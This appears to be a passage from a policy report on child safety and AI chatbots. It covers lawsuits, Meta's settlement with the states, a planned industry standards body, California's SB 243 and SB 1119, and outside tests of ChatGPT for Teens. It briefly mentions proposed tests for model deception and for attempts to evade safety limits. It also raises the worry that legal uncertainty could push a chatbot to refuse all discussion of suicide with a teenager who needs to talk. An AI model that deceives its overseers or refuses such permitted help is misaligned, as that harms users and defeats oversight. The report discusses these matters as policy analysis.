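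Deception law can discourage developers from making useful promises. The promises most useful to customers are specific and easy to check, which also makes them the easiest to use against a company in court. A developer that promises nothing is hard to sue for breaking its word, so its lawyers may prefer silence or a vague sentence about caring for young people. The eight states partly avoid this problem by adding legal claims about children's data, some of them under privacy laws that apply regardless of what the company has said.

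The law also does little to stop a company from withdrawing a promise. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, warns that companies can quietly drop voluntary child-safety measures that do not suit their business. A company takes a legal risk if it leaves the old promise on its website, but it is much harder to accuse of deception if it announces the change, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to stop training.

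### Suits by families

Families can sue without showing that the company broke a promise. In a negligence suit, they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In many product-liability suits, they have to show that the design was defective, but not that the company was careless.

Industry norms matter in both kinds of case because a court can consider what other companies were doing. *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US case, concerned two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Their crews had missed the weather warnings because the tugs had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A chatbot developer therefore cannot excuse itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless. If one developer starts sending alerts to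 parents, families suing the others can point to those alerts as evidence that the precaution was possible.

Garcia's suit against Character Technologies and Google produced the most important early ruling. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as free speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. She let Garcia pursue most of her claims, including the claim that the app's design was defective, and kept Google in the case. The trial was due in November 2026, but the companies agreed that January to settle with Garcia and several other families.

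The terms of the settlement are not public, and no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell Setzer's death. The settlement ended the case and probably brought the families money, but it did not give other developers a ruling on which safeguards the law requires. Judge Conway's decision does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

The Raines' suit against OpenAI appears to be pending, with no reported settlement or verdict. In October 2025, the family added an allegation that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on self-harm conversations in the year before Adam's death. In November, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. If the chatbot also helped him plan his death, a jury would have to decide how much those messages counted.

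Many more cases have followed. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four new suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). California has coordinated many of the earlier cases in a single proceeding, where a ruling on a shared legal question could affect all of them. OpenAI therefore has more to lose from each ruling.

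Lawsuits are a limited way to enforce good behaviour. They come after someone has been hurt, they take years, and a company that runs out of money, as Character Technologies did, may have little left to pay later claimants. They also help least with harms that leave no clear injury, such as when a teenager gives up friends for a chatbot.

### A settlement that depends on rivals

Meta's settlement with the states addresses the free-rider problem. It sets court-enforceable limits on how Meta treats young users, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), and makes part of the settlement depend on what Meta's competitors do.

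Under the main agreement, Meta guarantees $12 billion. It will pay this over ten years, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Meta will pay about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). In that case, Meta must also tighten its own limits on night-time and daily use. YouTube and TikTok would each pay about $5.3 billion, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026).

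In the example of two competing firms, a company with strict limits loses customers to one with looser limits. Meta avoids part of that loss by accepting the toughest limits only after its rivals do, and the states have an extra $5 billion incentive to pursue those rivals. A competitor can meet the condition by settling, by coming under a law that imposes the same duties, or by complying voluntarily, but only if that compliance is "verified". The condition can also lapse if a similar new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers who use it for half an hour a day over four months. The negotiators evidently expected teenagers to move to whichever app had the fewest limits.

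Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections, saying "we cannot do it alone". Platformer described this as a prisoner's dilemma that Meta was presenting as moral leadership, and argued that Congress should set such rules. Meta's motive matters less to a teenager than whether the limits work, but it affected which limits Meta was willing to propose. Critics told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal leaves infinite scroll in place and relies heavily on parents.

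An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, although the auditor's recommendations are not binding. The reports will probably be confidential, so parents may never see the results. Fortune (2026) noted that the agreement still needed a judge's approval at the end of August.

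The settlement concerns Facebook and Instagram, and chatbot developers have no comparable agreement with the states. The October suits against OpenAI could lead to one. If OpenAI settled alone, it would have the same reason as Meta to ask for terms that also bind its competitors.

### App stores and auditors

Apple and Google can remove chatbot apps from their stores, which gives them a power similar to the one console makers have over games. Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr from its store in November 2018 after child sexual abuse material got past Tumblr's filters. Less than three weeks later, Tumblr announced a ban on nearly all adult content, a large change made faster than most courts could have achieved it.

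The stores have used this power less firmly on chatbots. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok over Grok's sexualised images, but both apps stayed available. Google also has its own chatbot, which gives it a conflict of interest whichever way it decides. Even if a store removed a chatbot's app, the chatbot's website would stay open. Developers supply the information behind their apps' age ratings, and those ratings are among the claims that the eight states call misleading.

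Auditors can find a problem, but someone else has to make the company fix it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She listed agreed measurement standards, a way to report failures to outsiders and a requirement to correct them. Responsible Care's certifiers had few of these tools.

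### The standards body that three developers are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals and is funded by its members' fees.

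Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggested that developers of the most powerful models should submit them for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, for deception and for attempts to get around safety limits. Industry would provide most of the money, and independent experts and open-source developers would sit on the board. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

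Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted federal oversight and hoped the proposed AI watchdog could start work before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

The version now in preparation is weaker than either. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies had first wanted federal oversight,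 but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. Stan adds that SAFA's enforcement powers remain unspecified.

According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and approve auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made, a job that nobody has now. In September the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive and had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment must hire auditors by 31 December, so they may choose them before SAFA exists to approve any.

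These plans do not cover vulnerable users. Hassabis's essay does not mention children, suicide or emotional dependence, and it exempts every model below the frontier. SAFA could add tests for crisis responses later, and OpenAI already has some it could contribute. But the scheme would still leave out many companion chatbots, as most of the joint promises did.

### Why FINRA can punish its members

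FINRA's power comes from law. The Securities Exchange Act requires almost every firm that buys and sells securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. A broker that loses its membership can no longer do that business. In terms of the earlier numbers, membership is worth as much as the whole firm, so nearly any broker would rather pay to comply than be expelled.

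The government also controls FINRA through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot exercise that much power without government supervision.

SAFA would have no such backing. Unless a law or a large customer required membership, an expelled developer could release its next model immediately. Membership could become more valuable without Congress if, for example, insurers, schools or app stores required it. Game ratings gained their force in much the same way, because shops and console makers insisted on them. No insurer, school system or app store has publicly committed to requiring SAFA membership.

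### The "cartel" objection and competition law

Some developers oppose the standards body because of who is setting it up. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails and that "the dispute is over who writes them". A large company can spread the cost of testing across a billion users, while a small competitor may have to delay a product to afford it.

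According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body for AI. 李 relays a report that the White House plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. In August, Meta had told TikTok and YouTube that one company could not protect teenagers alone. Meta was already bound then and wanted its rivals to join it, whereas a standards body for AI would have added new limits on Meta.

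Supporters can reply that Hassabis's design leaves start-ups and universities alone and gives open-source developers seats on the board. The benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier would apply to everyone. Whether these answers hold depends on how the founders write the rules. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be in the first round of tests, and that some people in the industry fear they would have little say in the standards.

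US competition law supports the objection. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a national society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1988, the court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a standards meeting with its supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code.

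Antitrust law also weakens a private body's penalties. King and Lenox note that it often restricts how far members of an industry can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement, which was one reason the chemical association enforced its rules gently. If several developers agreed to boycott a company that failed their tests, the agreement could be illegal even if the company's chatbot was dangerous.

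Competition law allows developers to share research on how to answer a suicidal user, publish results from a common test or adopt a standard that any company is free to meet. An agreement to limit teenagers to one hour a day would be riskier, because it restricts how much of the product each company supplies. So the safeguards that reduce use the most, and therefore depend most on rivals adopting them too, are also the hardest for rivals to agree on without a government. In the securities industry, the SEC's supervision protects many of FINRA's rules from antitrust claims. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost the prospect of similar protection when they went ahead without federal oversight.

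## How the threat of law shapes industry norms

Chatbot developers may behave alike because they all expect the same law, rather than because they follow an industry norm. In September 2025, the week OpenAI promised parental controls, Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* suggested that some companies were tightening their rules "in a possible bid to ward off federal regulation".

A company's conduct gives some clue to how it is responding to a possible law. If it wants to prevent the law, it would probably oppose the bill and relax its safeguards if the bill fails. If it wants to soften the law, it would probably join the negotiations and favour rules that match its existing product. If it is preparing for the law, it would probably build what the text requires, including the parts that reduce use of its product.

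### Government steps and company announcements

The table sets the main US government steps beside what companies announced in the same weeks.

| Period | Government step | Company announcement |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to technology companies (25 August) | xAI: Kids Mode for Grok (19 August); Meta: new rules for teenagers (late August) |
| September 2025 | California and Delaware write to OpenAI (5 September); FTC inquiry (11 September); Senate hearing on chatbots (16 September) | OpenAI: promise of parental controls (2 September), age prediction plan (16 September), launch of parental controls (29 September) |
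| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 and its governor vetoes AB 1064 (13 October); senators introduce the GUARD Act (28 October) | Meta: parental controls for chatbot characters (17 October); Character.AI: ban on minors in open-ended chat (29 October) |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general write to developers (9 December) | OpenAI and Anthropic: steps to identify minors (18 December) |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect (1 January) | OpenAI: joint ballot measure (9 January), wider age prediction (20 January) |
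| August and September 2026 | California's legislature passes SB 1119 (31 August); the governor signs it (10 September) | OpenAI: ChatGPT for Teens (18 August), public support for SB 1119 (31 August) |

Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* reports that 44 attorneys general warned companies they would be held accountable for their decisions on child safety. The FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

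Officials were so active that autumn that a company announcement was likely to come within days of a government step even if the company wasn't reacting to it. On 39 of the 68 days from 25 August to 31 October, at least one government step in the table had occurred that day or in the week before, so an announcement on a random date had a 57% chance of following one that closely. Four of the six company announcements in that period did, which is about what chance predicts.

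Companies can also respond to a bill while it is still being debated. SB 243 had been before California's legislature since January 2025, so OpenAI could have had it in mind when it introduced break reminders that August, two months before the bill became law. Legislators can also copy what companies already do, so a match between a law and a product doesn't show which influenced the other.

The December letter's demands give slightly better evidence. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an official analysis of the California bill, lists all 16. One was to fit conversations to the user's age, and OpenAI and Anthropic both announced work towards that nine days after the letter. But both had begun the work before the letter, and neither announcement included the demanded changes to how the companies were run, such as separating revenue goals from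 safety decisions.

Governor Gavin Newsom's October veto of AB 1064 comes closer to a test, because companies that had added safeguards only to stop the bill could then have relaxed them. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit conversation. The state could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday. Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it could unintentionally ban minors from using companion chatbots at all.

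The day after the veto, Altman announced erotica for verified adults. In the California Assembly Democratic Caucus's *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, said this proved that "AI companies will never regulate themselves". But her bill was about minors, and companies kept adding protections for them. Meta announced its parental controls four days after the veto, and Character.AI announced its ban 12 days later.

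The threat of law remained. Newsom promised to develop another bill in 2026, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). In Congress, the GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions and require age verification. It would also make it a crime to provide chatbots that sexually exploit minors or promote suicide, with fines of up to $100,000, according to Washington Examiner's *AI intimacy is turning abusive. Congress must act*. Character.AI announced its ban the day after senators introduced the bill. The company cannot have planned the ban overnight, but if it expected Congress to require one, it had less to lose by acting first.

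### What SB 243 requires

SB 243, by state senator Steve Padilla, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. According to the committee's analysis, the definition can include general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The law exempts customer service bots and video game characters.

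A company may offer a companion chatbot only if it has a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. It must also tell users that they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

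Before Newsom signed SB 243, OpenAI already did much of what the law required, including referring suicidal users to crisis lines and reminding users to take breaks. Legislators had replaced independent audits with self-reporting, which was less demanding, and some supporters then withdrew, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. SB 243 probably required more change from small companion services than from OpenAI. The main change for OpenAI was that it could no longer drop the crisis referrals and break reminders in California at will.

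### SB 1119, or Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119 into law on 10 September 2026 along with other bills on children's online safety, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The Senate had passed it by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. The law is named after Adam Raine, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

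Most of the duties apply only to companies that allow minors to use their chatbots. Anthropic doesn't, so it mainly has to check ages and publish how it does so. The table compares the law's main requirements with what developers were already doing.

| Requirement of SB 1119 | Earlier voluntary practice |
|---|---|
| Determine users' ages, or give everyone the protections for children | OpenAI used age prediction; Anthropic looked for signs of underage users |
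| Refer children at risk of suicide to crisis services | OpenAI and Meta did this, and also alerted parents |
| Take reasonable steps to prevent romance, claims of feelings and encouragement of emotional reliance | OpenAI had similar rules for users under 18 |
| Limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the setting | OpenAI had break reminders; Meta's parental controls included daily limits |
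| Restrict memory of past chats by default | OpenAI let parents turn memory off |
| Have an independent child safety audit by 2029 | OpenAI had called for audits across the industry |

The time limits are much stricter than a reminder, but they would affect few ChatGPT users, because teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. They would affect a companion service much more. Character.AI's users average about two hours a day, which is the law's daily limit, although the company no longer offers minors open-ended chat.

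Until 2032, California's audit rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, which favours companion services. Character.AI, for example, would earn about $64 million a year if every month matched its best. The exemption spares small companies a cost that might close them, but it also covers some of the companies whose users form the closest attachments to chatbots.

Under the text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), if a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, the company can either notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis helpline. It must try to notify a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. Lecher describes a stricter rule, writing that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

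Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If a careless update affected 100,000 children, the maximum penalty for negligence would be $500 million. A 5% chance of paying that would be an expected cost of $25 million.

SB 1119 repeals SB 243's separate duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder, and does not delay the repeal. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old duties appear to end six months before most of the new ones begin. The rules on preventing suicide content remain in force throughout. If companies keep their reminders during those months, that would be some evidence that they don't need a legal duty to do so, although they would also know that new rules were coming.

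### OpenAI, Common Sense Media and the ballot measure

SB 1119 draws on a proposal that OpenAI had backed. In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law to voters. If it passes, legislators can usually change it only if the law itself allows it or voters agree, so whoever drafts it has unusual control over the wording.

Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. After the veto, OpenAI and Common Sense Media pursued competing ballot measures, which they merged on 9 January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the measure would require age checks, prohibit simulated romance with children, give parents more control and ban advertising aimed at children.

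The agreement probably suited both sides. OpenAI no longer faced a rival measure, and Common Sense Media gained a rich ally in place of an opponent. Other child safety groups were angry, and in March they published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". One group, Children Now, later said the measure had many loopholes and seriously limited enforcement.

By April the partners had paused the campaign but kept its committee open, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). By July they had halted it. The measure never reached voters, but legislators used its framework for SB 1119, so OpenAI's failed campaign still helped set the starting point for the law.

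### How the bill changed over the summer

Between the version of 25 June and the final text, legislators made SB 1119 stricter about what chatbots may say and weaker on enforcement.

They added duties to prevent chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. Some children's groups had asked for a clear ban on simulated intimacy. The rule on flattery also became easier to apply. The June version covered flattery only if it was likely to undermine the user's judgement and its main purpose or effect was to increase use. The final version covers praise that is "disproportionate to the context".

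The June version required yearly audits and alerts to linked parents within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm. The final law allows the helpline alternative and requires an audit only every two years after the first. Legislators also removed punitive damages and a plan to let researchers study audit data, and a child can now sue over emotional harm only if it amounts to serious distress. Some of this had support outside industry, since Oakland Privacy, which wanted the bill to protect adults as well, had also recommended audits every two years.

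OpenAI had a particular interest in memory. The June version would have made chatbots delete children's conversations within 48 hours by default. The final law still turns memory off by default for under-16s, but lets companies with effective protections leave it on for older teenagers. It also exempts information needed for a child's safety. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) praised legislators for trying to preserve "responsible uses of memory", saying that memory helps ChatGPT recognise concerning patterns. The argument is reasonable, because some warning signs appear only across several conversations, but memory also gives users a reason to keep returning to the same product.

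The letter is dated Friday 28 August, when legislators amended the bill to narrow families' right to sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, citing Politico, reported that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week. It is unclear whether he influenced the amendments, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. On 31 August, the day of the final vote, *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (O’Leary, 2026) cited the newly launched ChatGPT for Teens as an example of the bill's approach.

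OpenAI's conduct in 2026 looks more like an effort to soften and prepare for a law than to prevent one. The company fought the 2025 bill, then helped write an alternative and supported a law with audits, large penalties and a right for families to sue. It may have decided that some law was inevitable.

### Similar bills in six states

Google's record in other states is a stronger example of a company seeking exemptions. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with changes that helped companies.

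Every bill except Georgia's had an exemption for chatbots that are part of another service, which could have excluded popular chatbots from Google and Meta. The bills also limited lawsuits, in some cases by letting only the state's attorney general enforce the rules. Some protections for minors applied only if a company knew or was reasonably certain that the user was a minor, so a company could have avoided those duties by not looking closely at users' ages.

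Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and suggested changes to the wording at a hearing in Hawaii. It did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". His group objected to the provisions on identifying minors because it believed Hawaii's wording could force companies to verify users' ages or collect too much data on their behaviour.

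By September, NPR was reporting on the same issue nationally. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google was pushing for loopholes while helping to write safety laws, and that technology companies were trying to exempt some of their key products. The report features Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana died by suicide at 13. Juliana's family says Character.AI's chatbots manipulated her for months. Colorado's bill had passed by then, and the campaign group Tech Oversight called it "Big Tech's Chatbot Bill" in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*.

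Both companies and advocacy groups write model bills. EPIC, a US privacy group, offers legislators its *People-First Chatbot Bill*, which treats chatbots as products whose makers are liable for injuries. Similar wording in several states' bills therefore shows that someone shared a draft, but it doesn't show that the draft was bad.

### Who gains when companies write the rules

The example of two competing firms shows why a careful company might want a law. A strict firm gets a payoff of 3 when its rival is loose, but 6 if a law makes both firms strict. It benefits because its rival has to bear the same cost, and users benefit because the safeguard spreads. OpenAI, which already had age prediction and rules for teenagers, stood to gain in this way.

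But a firm does even better if the law binds only its rival. It can be loose while the rival is strict, which raises its payoff to 8. A company that helps write a law therefore has a reason to ask for strong rules in general and an exemption for itself.

An exemption is easier to defend if it depends on how risky the product is. A shopping assistant inside a website probably doesn't need rules written for companion chatbots. But a lonely teenager can become as attached to a chatbot inside a social network as to one with its own app, so exempting every built-in chatbot protects some companies whose products may be just as dangerous. California's audit exemption is different because OpenAI still has to pay for audits while smaller rivals do not. That is hard to explain as an attempt by OpenAI to burden its competitors, though the company did gain more freedom to use memory.

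### Industry standards or a duty of care

Some critics of these laws would leave more to companies and parents. Ambrose (2026) makes this case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank whose donors include technology companies. She argues that bans deprive children of useful tools, and that checking every user's age makes companies collect more personal information. She also argues that nearly 100 state bills could produce conflicting rules that are expensive to follow and don't protect children well.

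Ambrose prefers parental controls because families differ, and she wants companies to develop shared standards. She also proposes an opt-in setting that lets a parent tell a device once that its user is a child, so that apps can check for this. She thinks some law is still needed, including on conversations about suicide. But she advises against time limits, content restrictions, bans on targeted advertising and rules about sycophancy, all of which appear in some form in SB 1119.

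The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions* proposes that AI companies jointly set rules for children's use and show that they follow them. The centre belongs to BBB National Programs, which has run self-regulation schemes for more than 50 years. The centre says this approach would be faster than legislation and more reliable than each company policing itself. But a careless company can decline to join, and parental controls protect only children whose parents use them. Companies may also be less willing to join if legislators stop threatening to act.

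The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill from senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would write the emphasis on parents into law. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reported in April that the bill would make companies build "family accounts" through which parents control how children use chatbots. Children under 13 would need one, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). Congress was still debating this bill and the GUARD Act in June, according to ITIF's *How to Protect Kids From Chatbots Without Bans* (2026).

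Others want a legal duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm without listing every step. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* argues that this would replace case-by-case reactions with one standard for the industry. Courts would ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, so they would probably expect less of a small start-up than of a large company. A general duty could also cover new dangers without another law.

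The drawback of a general duty is that a company might not learn what was reasonable until after an injury and a trial, whereas SB 1119 requires it to set a two-hour limit. Faced with that uncertainty, it might make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, even with a teenager who needs to talk. As in negligence suits, one developer's voluntary safeguard could also raise the standard for the others. That might discourage a company from adding one first, if its lawyers feared creating a standard it would later have to meet.

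Any of these laws could fail in court. Axios notes that many state laws on children's online safety have fallen to First Amendment challenges. The California committee's staff expect chatbot rules to be safer from such challenges, because a chatbot's words do not express a message that a person chose in advance. They cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, that First Amendment protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices. No authoritative ruling has settled the question, so companies do not know how much of the law they are preparing for will survive.

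## Whether announced safeguards change what chatbots do

A company can truthfully announce a safeguard that helps few people. OpenAI's parental alerts cover a teenager only if ChatGPT treats the account as a teenager's and a parent has linked to it, and they help only if an alert arrives in time. Other safeguards, such as crisis referrals, don't need a parent but work only if they change what the chatbot says. Outside testers have now measured whether several companies meet some of these conditions.

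### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

Common Sense Media set up a testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, in May 2026. On 7 October it called ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes five main failures: parental alerts that did not arrive, missed crisis referrals, replies that sounded like a friend's, homework tools that were easy to avoid, and adult accounts that never switched to teen mode.

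Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. Most of their accounts gave ages from 13 to 17, and some were linked to a parent's account. The prompts included 390 about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, and testers sent them from 13-year-olds' accounts in both rounds.

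| What ChatGPT's reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

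The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the 74% in the fourth row. But ChatGPT missed 23% before the launch, and the difference of about six prompts could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, about 20 prompts, is less likely to be. On depression, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, and on suicide and self-harm from 88% to 77%. On substance use it rose from 4% to 58%.

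ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, almost every reply to these 201 prompts contained one, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. The institute's clinicians still thought much of the advice was sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food.

Teen mode may not have caused the declines. The institute says it cannot separate the effect of the new settings from that of any change in the underlying model, and OpenAI released new models in September, during the second round of tests.

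To test the alerts, the institute linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts. Testers posed as four teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, and talked about it explicitly for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. Tests that ran for weeks produced four alerts. Before the launch, one came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour. In the institute's earlier tests, some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes.

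*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. OpenAI told the institute that linking took about three hours, and later added this to a help page. The institute found that some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark and some had not, but did not say how many.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on a long history of worrying chats, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI's explanation fits much of the same evidence, because the accounts that produced alerts had existed for weeks. It does not explain why some accounts past the three-hour mark produced no alerts, or why one alert took three days. Repeating the test on accounts linked a day earlier would resolve most of the dispute. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who linked accounts during a crisis would have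 received no alerts for the first few hours.

Other safeguards appeared as promised but changed little. When testers asked ChatGPT to do their homework with Study mode off, a reminder suggesting Study mode appeared in 91% of cases. ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% of assignments before the launch. Parents can set Study Hours, but a teenager can leave Study mode by deleting a short tag from a message. OpenAI told Fried that this flexibility was deliberate.

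Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared during three-hour sessions split across several chats. OpenAI found that nearly half of teenage conversations paused or ended soon after a reminder, but that finding is therefore not evidence about heavy users who keep opening new chats.

ChatGPT's friendlier behavior also changed little after the launch. The institute sent 168 prompts about everyday teenage life in both rounds and got mostly the same replies. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It refused direct requests for romantic role-play, but when a tester implied they were already in a relationship by asking, "Are you cheating on me?", it replied as a partner.

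### The institute's ratings and its funders

A chatbot can be rated "unacceptable" even if it usually behaves well. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the institute weighs a harm's severity against its likelihood rather than averaging good and bad results. For clear crisis disclosures, it requires a success rate of at least 95%. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five severe harms tested: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. On suicide and self-harm, it offered some resource 88% of the time in both rounds, so it would have failed before the launch too.

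The ratings below come from lists published by the Youth AI Safety Institute and Common Sense Media.

| Product | Date | Risk to young users |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 2025 | Unacceptable |
| Gemini's versions for under-13s and teenagers | 2025 | High |
| ChatGPT | October 2025 | High |
| Grok | January 2026 | Unacceptable |
| Claude | March 2026 | Moderate |
| AI features in Google Search | July 2026 | Unacceptable |
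| ChatGPT, including ChatGPT for Teens | October 2026 | Unacceptable |

ChatGPT's rating has worsened, but the institute warns against treating this as a measure of change because it added harder tests between ratings. The ratings are also an imperfect ranking of chatbots' replies, because the institute judges a failure more harshly when a product reaches millions of children, which counts against ChatGPT and Google Search.

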